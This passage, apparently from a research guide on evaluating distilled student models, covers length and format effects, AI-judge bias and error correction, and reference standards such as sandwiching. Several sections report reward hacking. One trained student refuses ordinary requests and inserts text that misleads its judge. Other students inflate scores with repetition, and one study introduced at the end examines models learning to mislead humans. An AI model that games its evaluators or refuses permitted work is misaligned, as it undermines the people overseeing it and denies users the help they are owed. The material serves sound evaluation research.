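A longer reply may be better because it contains a warning or a worked step that the shorter one lacks. The regression uses only lengths and verdicts, so if a student's longer replies are also its more informative ones, φ absorbs some of the value of that information. Setting the length difference to zero then removes some of the real improvement along with the effect of padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length.

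Training experiments also suggest that length can affect the quality of an answer. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) describes four students trained directly on a commercial model's answers, which averaged only 247 tokens. All four students gradually shortened their own answers, and their scores fell substantially. A student that omits intermediate steps may become less accurate, although the decline could have other causes.

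A developer can control for length by giving both models the same target length and comparing their answers. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply to each patient. They were studying whether people could recognise and trust the chatbot's replies, but the same instruction works for comparing quality. It favours a model that is good at writing to a set length, so the developer should check the length of the replies and repeat the comparison at several targets. If the student wins at 50, 150 and 300 words, wordiness is an unlikely explanation. If it wins only at 300, its advantage may come from material that doesn't fit in shorter answers.

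If the replies already exist, a developer can limit the comparison to pairs of similar length. This requires no regression, but it discards data. If only 100 of 800 pairs differ by less than 10% in length, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points. The remaining questions may also be unusual, for instance because they have short factual answers. A looser version calculates one win rate for questions where the tested model wrote more and another for questions where it wrote less, then averages the two. Dubois and colleagues found this version easier to game than their regression. Cutting bad replies short raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points under the regression.

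Scoring individual claims helps separate quality from length. Suppose a teacher's reply about a medicine makes six relevant claims, all correct. The student's reply is twice as long, makes eight correct claims and one wrong one, and repeats itself three times. Counting each distinct claim once gives the student credit for the two extra facts but not for the repetition. If a correct claim earns one point and a wrong claim loses *p* points, the student scores 8 − *p* and the teacher scores 6, so the student does better only if *p* is less than 2. Someone still has to decide which claims are relevant, or the student could gain points by adding true but useless ones.

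A rubric lists in advance the weighted criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. Training on rubric scores can still inflate the length of replies. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on medical questions in two ways. In the first, an AI judge scored the student's replies against the rubric, and the replies became much longer. In the second, the student learned without a judge, from a copy of itself that could see the rubric.

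| | Rubric score on similar medical questions | Rubric score on HealthBench, another medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| Trained with the judge | 35.5 | 32.9 |
| Trained on the copy that saw the rubric | 37.0 | 30.1 |

The second student reached its best quality at roughly half the first student's length, so much of the first student's extra length was unnecessary for its score on similar questions. But the first student led on HealthBench, and some of the added text may have been useful there.

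### When the teacher's own signal rewards length

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. A token's score is its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely. The score reflects what the teacher would write and doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right.

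*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a student can raise its average score per token by changing only the length of its solution. Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens with a total score of −60, an average of −0.6. Adding 900 filler tokens that each score 0 raises the average to −0.06. Stopping early can also raise the average. If the first ten tokens restate the problem in words the teacher scores highly and total +3, ending there gives an average of +0.3, whereas a full attempt might average less than zero. The paper reports both patterns in maths training, where the average score from the teacher kept rising while accuracy fell.

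Repetition is an especially effective kind of filler. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained three pairs of students and teachers on maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, but then, within about 30 training steps, almost all of the students' attempts began hitting the length limit, often repeating the same text, and accuracy dropped sharply. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up roughly 30% of the text and scored four to nine times as high as other tokens. Some students could produce such text even before training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) prints three attempts from one untrained student, all from the group its teacher scored highest. Each is almost entirely one repeated string, with no readable answer.

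Some of the lengthening occurs because the student and teacher tend to end their replies with different special markers. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens even when both models come from the same family. The teacher then gives the student's marker a low score, and the student learns not to stop. In one Qwen3 student, the probability of its usual marker at the end of an attempt fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Scoring all the markers as one decision to stop greatly reduced the problem in three model families, but one K2-Horizon student's replies still grew to the length limit late in training.

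A student's test score can rise while its replies get worse in other ways. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports a student whose score improved modestly while its replies grew much longer and more of them repeated themselves or hit the length limit. Developers should report length, repetition and the share of cut-off replies alongside accuracy. They can also plot score against length across training methods, as *D²-OPD* (2026) does to argue that longer responses do not explain its gain.

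Limiting extreme token scores is one remedy. When Wang and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a teacher of the same size, the student scored 44.4 on the 2024 AIME and the teacher 41.9, but both averaged 33.4 over the four competition sets tested. The student had caught up with its teacher, although the 2024 result alone would have made it look better.

### Whether the scorer can find the answer

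Most automatic tests use a program to find the final answer in a reply and compare it with the answer key. A student trained to answer in the format that program expects can have an advantage over a teacher that was not. Format may also explain why Abdin and colleagues measured a lower MATH score for Llama-3.3 than Meta did.

Yang and colleagues found a case where answer formatting made students appear to surpass their teacher. Their grading program read the answer from the last line, after the word "Answer:". The teacher, Qwen3-4B, often wrote its answer as a displayed formula that could run over several lines, and the program missed it. The teacher scored 6.28%, below several versions of the student. After the team changed the program to read such formulas, without relaxing what counted as correct, the teacher's score rose to 24.34%.

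Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain can come from format. He compared four 7-billion-parameter models, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on maths, with their untrained versions on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points when answer-reading programs copied from public test kits scored the replies. It was only 4.0 points when a program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text scored the same replies, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. The untrained models mostly wrote sentences such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones more often put the letter in the box that maths tests use.

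The measured change varied widely between programs, even on the same set of replies. On 500 school science questions, two programs that read only the box measured a gain of 30.6 points. One that also looked for letters in the text measured a gain of 1.0 point, and one that looked for a line beginning "Answer:" measured a loss of 1.8 points.

The share of a gain due to format varies greatly between models. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another method, Lyu put it at about 2%, with wide uncertainty. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student's accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 40% to 76.5% under strict reading and from 46% to 77% under lenient reading, so format explains about 5.5 of the 36.5 points, or 15%, and most of the gain is real.

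A change in formatting can also look like the effect a study is testing for. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a wrong hint would mislead a model. Without the hint, 154 of 400 answers counted as correct, and with it, none did. But every answer marked wrong was correct and was followed by a source label that the prompt had asked for. When the researchers deleted the label, all 800 answers counted as correct, so the hint had changed only how often the model added the label.

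Checking for such errors requires no new training. A developer can save both models' replies, score them with a second program, and read a sample of those marked wrong. The second program needs checking too, because it may find one model's answers more often than the other's. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the replies instead, the estimated share of the gain due to format was 77%, close to his program's figure.

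A developer can test whether training taught more than format by rewarding another copy of the student only for using the right format. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), format-only training matched training on correct answers for the first 15 steps and then stalled. After a short training run, a developer could therefore mistake a formatting gain for better reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the same control, and its students generally outscored those rewarded for format alone.

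Accepting more forms of an answer can eventually change what a test measures. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, had five AI tutors teach a simulated pupil, played by another model, and then gave the pupil a new problem. They scored the same 2,250 conversations under three rules:

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The exact answer appears in the pupil's reply | 42.1% |
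| The reply contains the right number, within a tolerance | 45.8% |
| An AI judge accepts a paraphrase or evidence of correct reasoning | 81.3% |

The choice of rule changed the result by 39 points, while the best and worst tutors differed by at most 7 under any one rule. Other AI judges gave similar results, and the judges agreed well with people on a sample, so the high figure did not come from one unusually lenient judge. Claiming that a tutor's pupils can produce the right answer requires one of the first two rules, while the third suits a claim that they understand the idea.

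## Checking the AI judge for bias

An AI judge can make more mistakes about one model than another, even when their replies have the same length and format. Suppose a teacher and its student each answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both models, but 20% of the teacher's wrong answers and 40% of the student's.

| | Points from right answers | Points from wrong answers | Score |
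|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% of 70 = 63 | 20% of 30 = 6 | 69% |
| Student | 90% of 70 = 63 | 40% of 30 = 12 | 75% |

The student appears to lead by six points, but the two models are equally accurate. If the judge had accepted 20% of wrong answers from both models, it would have shrunk a true 10-point lead to 7 points, but it could not have created a lead where none existed.

A single accuracy figure for the judge hides this problem. The judge in the example grades 84% of all answers correctly, which sounds acceptable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a real case. An automatic scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. It agreed with a reference rater, another language model, on 92% of 288 replies. But it wrongly flagged 33% of acceptable replies under one prompt and 3% under another. Those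 rates come from only 21 and 38 replies, so chance could explain much of the difference.

A check on 300 matched cases was more convincing. In the scorer's ratings, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. In the reference rater's ratings, the increase was 2.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Crayton compared prompts rather than models, but the same calculation applies to models.

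### Correcting the scores

A developer who knows how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers can work backwards from its score:

true accuracy = (score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

This gives (69 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 70% for the teacher and (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 70% for the student. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it for screening tests.

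To estimate the two acceptance rates, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. If the judge has graded so many answers that its own score is almost exact, then:

variance of corrected accuracy = [(1 − *a*)² × *w*(1 − *w*) / *m*₀ + *a*² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*₁] / (*r* − *w*)²

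Here *a* is the true accuracy, *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the human-checked sample. The denominator matters most, because when a judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, *r* − *w* is small and the uncertainty becomes very large.

In the example, measuring the gap between student and teacher to within ±6 points with 95% confidence takes about 820 human-checked answers from each model. Measuring it to within ±3 points takes four times as many. If people instead graded a random sample and the developer ignored the judge, about 450 answers per model would give the same 6-point margin.

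The correction needs fewer human labels than direct grading only when the judge is accurate enough. For a model that answers correctly 70% of the time, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the judge must accurately grade about 87% of the correct answers and 87% of the incorrect ones. None of the seven judges they tested against human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough by this formula, although GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval.

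A method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For a useless judge, it is close to zero, which leaves only the average of the human verdicts. In the example, this method needs only about 280 checked answers per model, but they must be a random sample of the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the share of right answers in the checked sample differs from the share in the answers being scored, though the first correction still works in that case.

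Small samples can make a correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of items had only three negative human labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. Crayton had 48 checked replies per prompt. The gap was 11.3 points on the automatic scorer and 7.0 on the reference rater, while the corrected gap was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

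### Why each model needs its own correction

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to both models halves the work but can increase a false lead. If the developer in the example uses the judge's average error rate on wrong answers, 30%, the corrected scores are 65% for the teacher and 75% for the student, and the false lead grows from 6 points to 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

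| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

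Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, ranked the models wrongly, and the shared correction made their errors about 2.2 and 1.6 times as large, respectively. Neither judge reliably distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. They accepted its right answers only 9 and 18 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 and 53 points for Qwen. Only the last method got the direction of the lead right, and it overstated the size about threefold.

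Fiedler advises developers to report the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and to weaken the claim if the rates are poor or clearly differ between models. The comparison can still be wrong when the rates pass this check. On mathematics questions, the difference in the judges' reliability could have been due to chance. The two models were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 5.7 and 8.9 points.

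### Judges that favour related models

Judges may treat models unequally because of where the models come from. The best-known example is self-preference, in which a judge rates its own replies higher than they deserve. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) compared two leaderboards to check for it. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was the judge, than on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), where people vote. A one-place difference for one model is weak evidence of the effect's size. If the teacher is also the judge, self-preference raises the teacher's score and can hide a real improvement in the student.

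Preference leakage helps the student when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data, because the student has picked up features the judge likes. To measure it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate students on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with each student's teacher judging in turn.

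The leakage score is based on the gap between a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge and its average win rate across the two judges, divided by that average. Suppose two students are equally good, but each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%. Each student then averages 50%, and the leakage score is 10 / 50 = 20%. The next table shows the scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with training data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

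| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It is the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and similar generation, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older generation, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The score was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between two of the student's own replies. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and grew steadily with the share of training data that came from a model related to the judge.

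The leakage score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is wrong, and it is zero if both have the same bias. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other, while all the large scores involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may score each other's students fairly, or they may both be biased toward the same style.

Comparing the AI judge's verdicts with human ones gives firmer evidence. Li and colleagues collected pairs of replies that people had already compared, where one reply in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly chose the model trained on its outputs more often than it wrongly chose the other model, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points.

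A judge can also favour a model it had no part in training. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions without giving the judges an answer key. They measured how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, they found a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

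In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had reversed their ranking.

A judge can show this bias without favoring familiar writing, because it will accept a wrong answer from any model that makes the same mistake it does. Distillation can pass a teacher's misconceptions to its student, and a judge that shares them will then accept many of the student's wrong answers, as in the example at the start. Where a correct answer exists, giving it to the judge should remove much of this problem.

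### A student that learned to mislead judges

The risk is greater when a judge's scores are the training signal, because the student learns whatever raises them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. The model scored replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning as gpt-oss-120b does.

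The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the chat models' replies to 1,000 new requests.

Students trained with judges that did not reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b, which had not supplied their rewards, rose at first and then collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Training with a larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Here, scoring the students with a separate judge was enough to expose the problem.

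Students trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also kept scoring higher when gpt-oss-120b judged them, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. But for a student based on Llama-3.1-8B, the higher scores didn't reflect better replies. In all 100 of its replies that were inspected, it declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge about what the request allowed and how good the reply was.

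The same student did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The table shows win rates in percent, including those of a second Llama student whose training judge compared pairs of replies.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
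| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compared pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scored single replies | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The second student also relied on text that misled the judge, and it nearly matched o3 in both categories. Anyone who saw only these scores would have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model had overtaken several of the best models of 2025.

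GPT-4.1 was not used in training, and it compared pairs of replies, whereas the training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored replies one at a time. The strategy therefore also worked on a judge it was not learned from. But OpenAI made both models, so the experiment does not show that judges from other developers would be equally easy to mislead. The two students based on Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2, so the result also depends on the starting model.

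Warning the judge did not help. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in a pilot and put rules against them in gpt-oss-120b's instructions. They later added rules aimed at this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

High agreement with the standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, was no protection either. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason but received a rubric for each request scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the student trained with the first judge collapsed under gpt-oss-120b's scoring, while the student trained with the second misled gpt-oss-120b as well. Liu and colleagues had measured agreement on ordinary replies, which contained nothing like what the students later produced. A human check of a judge therefore has to include replies from the finished student, though a few dozen would have been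 enough for the first Llama student.

### Evidence against family favouritism

Not every study finds that AI judges favour related models. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Granite and one Qwen, to coach dental hygiene students, using training data written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then scored 200 replies from each model on seven qualities, including correctness and safety.

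To test for favouritism, the researchers compared the gap between the two models' scores under a Qwen judge with the gap under a Gemma judge, which was related to neither model. They did the same with a Granite judge. Five of the 14 comparisons leaned towards favouritism, but none of those five was distinguishable from zero. The one clear difference was in the opposite direction, as the Qwen judge was 5 points less favourable to the Qwen model on correctness than the Gemma judge was.

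They also checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores became higher relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as training included more of Claude's data. No quality showed this change in both trained models.

These results rule out a large bias more convincingly than a small one. On instruction following, for example, the Qwen judge's estimated favouritism was 1.5 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +8.4. Many scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a preference to show. Both models had also learned to write from the same Claude-generated answers, which may have erased the features a related judge would recognise. The study is also consistent with Li and colleagues, who found only weak leakage when the judge and the data generator were distant members of one family.

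Fiedler's biology results also show no simple link between a judge's family and the model it favours. The Gemma judge wrongly placed the Gemma model behind Qwen by almost as much as the unrelated Mistral judge did. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge was stricter on output from its own developer's model, but the difference was a single item in a sample of 14. A developer should therefore measure a judge's error rates on the models being compared, because the judge's family is a poor predictor of which model it will favour.

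### Setting up the comparison

The evaluation judge should have had no role in training either model, whether as a teacher, a source of rewards or a writer of training data. A developer should also check for indirect roles. In the study by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b influenced the students' rewards only by teaching the judges that gave them.

In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a 0.6-billion-parameter one that summarises news articles. Three AI judges, from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, scored the summaries. None came from the teacher's or the student's model family. The judges saw the summaries in shuffled order with anonymous labels. They compared each summary with the original article, because comparing it with the teacher's summary would have rewarded imitation. Chaganti trusted a finding only if it held for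 each judge separately.

He also gave the judges 30 summaries paired with the wrong articles, and they rated none of them as faithful. This shows that the judges were reading the articles, but not that they could spot one invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary. Without human labels, he could not measure how often they missed such details.

Hiding the models' names is easy, but it does not remove the features that cause leakage. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the judges recognised their own students' replies no better than chance, but a small classifier could tell which of three students had written a reply 82% of the time. The replies therefore contained features that identified their source, even though the judges could not name it.

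Removing those traces has had mixed results. When another model rewrote the replies to neutralise their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of teachers but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for another. In the test against human verdicts, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias. The most effective method estimated the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusted for it, which cut the difference in error rates from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

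When a judge compares two replies, their order can also matter. Suppose the replies are equally good but the judge picks the first one 60% of the time. A student whose replies always come first wins 60% of the time. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the student wins 60% in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to the correct 50%. DeShong and colleagues avoided the problem by having the judges score each reply on its own.

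### Why a panel can share one error

Developers often use several judges and take a majority vote, but this does not reliably remove a bias the judges share. Suppose three judges each have the error rates from the opening example and err independently. The majority accepts 97.2% of right answers, 10.4% of the teacher's wrong answers and 35.2% of the student's. The teacher now scores 71.2% and the student 78.6%, so the vote increases the student's false lead from 6 points to 7.4. If the three judges make identical mistakes, the lead stays at 6 points.

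A much larger panel of independent judges would eventually reject nearly all wrong answers from both models. Real judges are far from independent, though. The usual way to express this is the effective number of judges:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports ρ = 0.39 for nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

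Using more varied judges helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes ten judges that together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors. The five-judge vote in Yue and Vance's experiments also failed because the judges shared errors.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of replies, treating their 1,000 votes as independent understates the variance by a factor of about 2.85. The true margin of error is then about 1.7 times the reported one. Counting each pair of replies as one observation avoids this.

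Even when developers can afford only a few human labels, the human-checked sample needs to include answers on which every judge agrees. The nine judges on the panel were unanimously wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Labeling only the answers that divide the panel would miss these shared errors.

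## Finding a reference standard when the teacher cannot judge

People can check an AI judge only if they can tell right answers from wrong ones themselves. Once a student model surpasses its teacher, the teacher can't reliably tell them apart either. When the two disagree, the student may be right or wrong, but the teacher will mark its answer wrong either way.

Suppose a student and its teacher answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 300. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 300, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 30 percentage points below the teacher's to 30 points above it with the same number of disagreements.

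A developer therefore needs another source of correct answers, but only for those 300 questions, because the two models score the same wherever they agree. If experts check a random 100 of the disagreements and side with the student on 60 and with the teacher on 40, the student's estimated lead is 30% × (60% − 40%) = 6 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. Checking all 300 would cut the standard error to about 1.7 points. This shortcut measures only the gap between the models, not how often both are wrong.

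### Standards that do not depend on the teacher

| Standard | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program's check or a recorded fact | whether an answer is right, even if nobody could have judged it | any quality that the check doesn't cover |
| Later events | whether a prediction came true | cases that nobody followed up |
| Stronger experts | errors that the teacher cannot see | errors that the experts also make |
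| Several independent labellers | what people in general would answer, with less random error | errors that most of them share |
| A known model that supplies the truth | exactly how training moves a student toward or away from the truth | whether the same happens outside the experiment |

Automated checks are the easiest to trust, but their quality varies. People wrote the tests for APPS, a set of programming problems, without a time limit, and each problem has 34 on average. A program that passes 34 such tests probably solves the problem, but one checked with only a few simple tests may not, even if it passes them all.

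Later events can settle questions that no expert can answer at the time, such as whether a company will go bankrupt. But evaluators have to wait for these events, which often cover a biased selection of cases. For example, hospitals mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious, so biopsies reveal few of the tumours that both the radiologist and the model missed.

Scoring against majority labels can rank a less accurate student above a more accurate one. Suppose most people share a misconception that makes the majority label wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that answers all 100 correctly scores 90. Another student that answers only 85 correctly, but gives the popular wrong answer on those ten, scores 95.

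### When a model supplies the truth

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) created a reference standard by treating the output of Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, as the truth. In their main experiment, on summarising news articles, an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student both first trained on a small set of Flan-T5-XL's summaries. The student then trained on the teacher's summaries of up to 200,000 articles, making 50 passes through the same set. Because the researchers could query all three models, they could measure on new articles how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's and from Flan-T5-XL's.

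The student kept moving closer to the teacher, but its distance from the truth shrank at first and then grew. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking, and they distinguish it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the student also did well on new articles when measured against the teacher, so a developer without access to the truth would have seen steady progress on a held-out test.

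The problem appeared only with long training on a fixed set of replies. Even then, the distance from the truth was stable for the first one to three passes. The problem did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote fresh replies throughout training. Variety in the prompts also mattered. With a fifth as many prompts and five replies to each, the student approached the teacher almost exactly as before but ended up further from the truth.

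They also found a warning sign that doesn't require ground truth. On a log-log plot, the student's distance from the teacher against training time was a straight line with fresh replies. With the fixed set, the curve bent away from that line when hacking began.

In these experiments the teacher was larger than the student and closer to the truth. Tiapkin and colleagues note that hacking would be easiest to produce if the student started out closer to the truth than the teacher. Weak-to-strong training usually starts this way. Closeness to Flan-T5-XL does not measure accuracy or honesty, so the experiments can show how copying goes wrong but not how often a real student's claims are false.

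### Sandwiching a model between non-experts and experts

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study the problem using real differences in expertise. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or anything they have written. The specialists then grade the result. Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

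*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses Ajeya Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any one doctor, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken writing. A group without medical training might accept only the advice that the model gives consistently and supports with sensible evidence. Doctors would then assess how well this worked, and if it failed, the group would try another method. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, because eventually there may be no specialists who know more than the model.

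Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants could chat with the 52-billion-parameter model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. The tasks were exam questions from MMLU and questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY dataset, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. The results for each task and condition came from four people's answers to 100 questions.

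| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, majority vote weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Their methods included asking for quotations they could look up in the story. On the exam questions, they also asked the model whether each answer option was true or false, clearing the conversation each time so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence the next reply.

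The table also shows how hard it is to set up a sandwich. On MMLU, the model beat unaided individuals but only matched four of them voting together. Bowman and colleagues had also excluded one of the original five participants from each task because those two people beat the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%. The design required excluding them, but this made it harder to notice people whom the model doesn't help.

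The participants could not always tell when they were right. On exam questions where their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted confident but false statements from the model. Without the answer key, nobody would have known which confident answers were wrong.

#### Correct answers inside the procedure

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of using the model worked. Participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task, so the feedback probably had little effect on their scores. But it removed a central part of the problem, which is deciding without feedback whether a method can be trusted.

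Correct answers play a larger role in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). A weak model commented on a stronger model's answers, and the strong model then revised them. The theory was that pointing to a missing condition is easier than solving the problem. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the strong model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, it rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

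Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues also reused bad critiques, where possible choosing ones that had led the strong model to abandon a right answer. With 16 attempts per IFEval question, the model solved 77.8% of questions at least once without critiques, 88.0% with bad critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones. Asking the model to revise without any critique would separate the effect of a second attempt from the effect of the critique.

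To train the strong model, they kept only critiques that led to a revised answer they could confirm was correct. This is a sensible way to use an answer key, but it makes the supervision stronger than the weak model alone could provide, so we can't infer from the trained model's scores what weak critics achieve on questions that nobody can check.

### When training raises approval but not accuracy

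If experts are too expensive, a developer may ask ordinary people to judge the student's answers under a time limit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such judgments remain reliable after training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score highly on a reward that imitates people's ratings.

The study used two tasks with a trustworthy reference standard. For QuALITY questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. For APPS problems, the model wrote programs. The QuALITY experiments used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest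 tests, which resembled what people checked in a pilot study.

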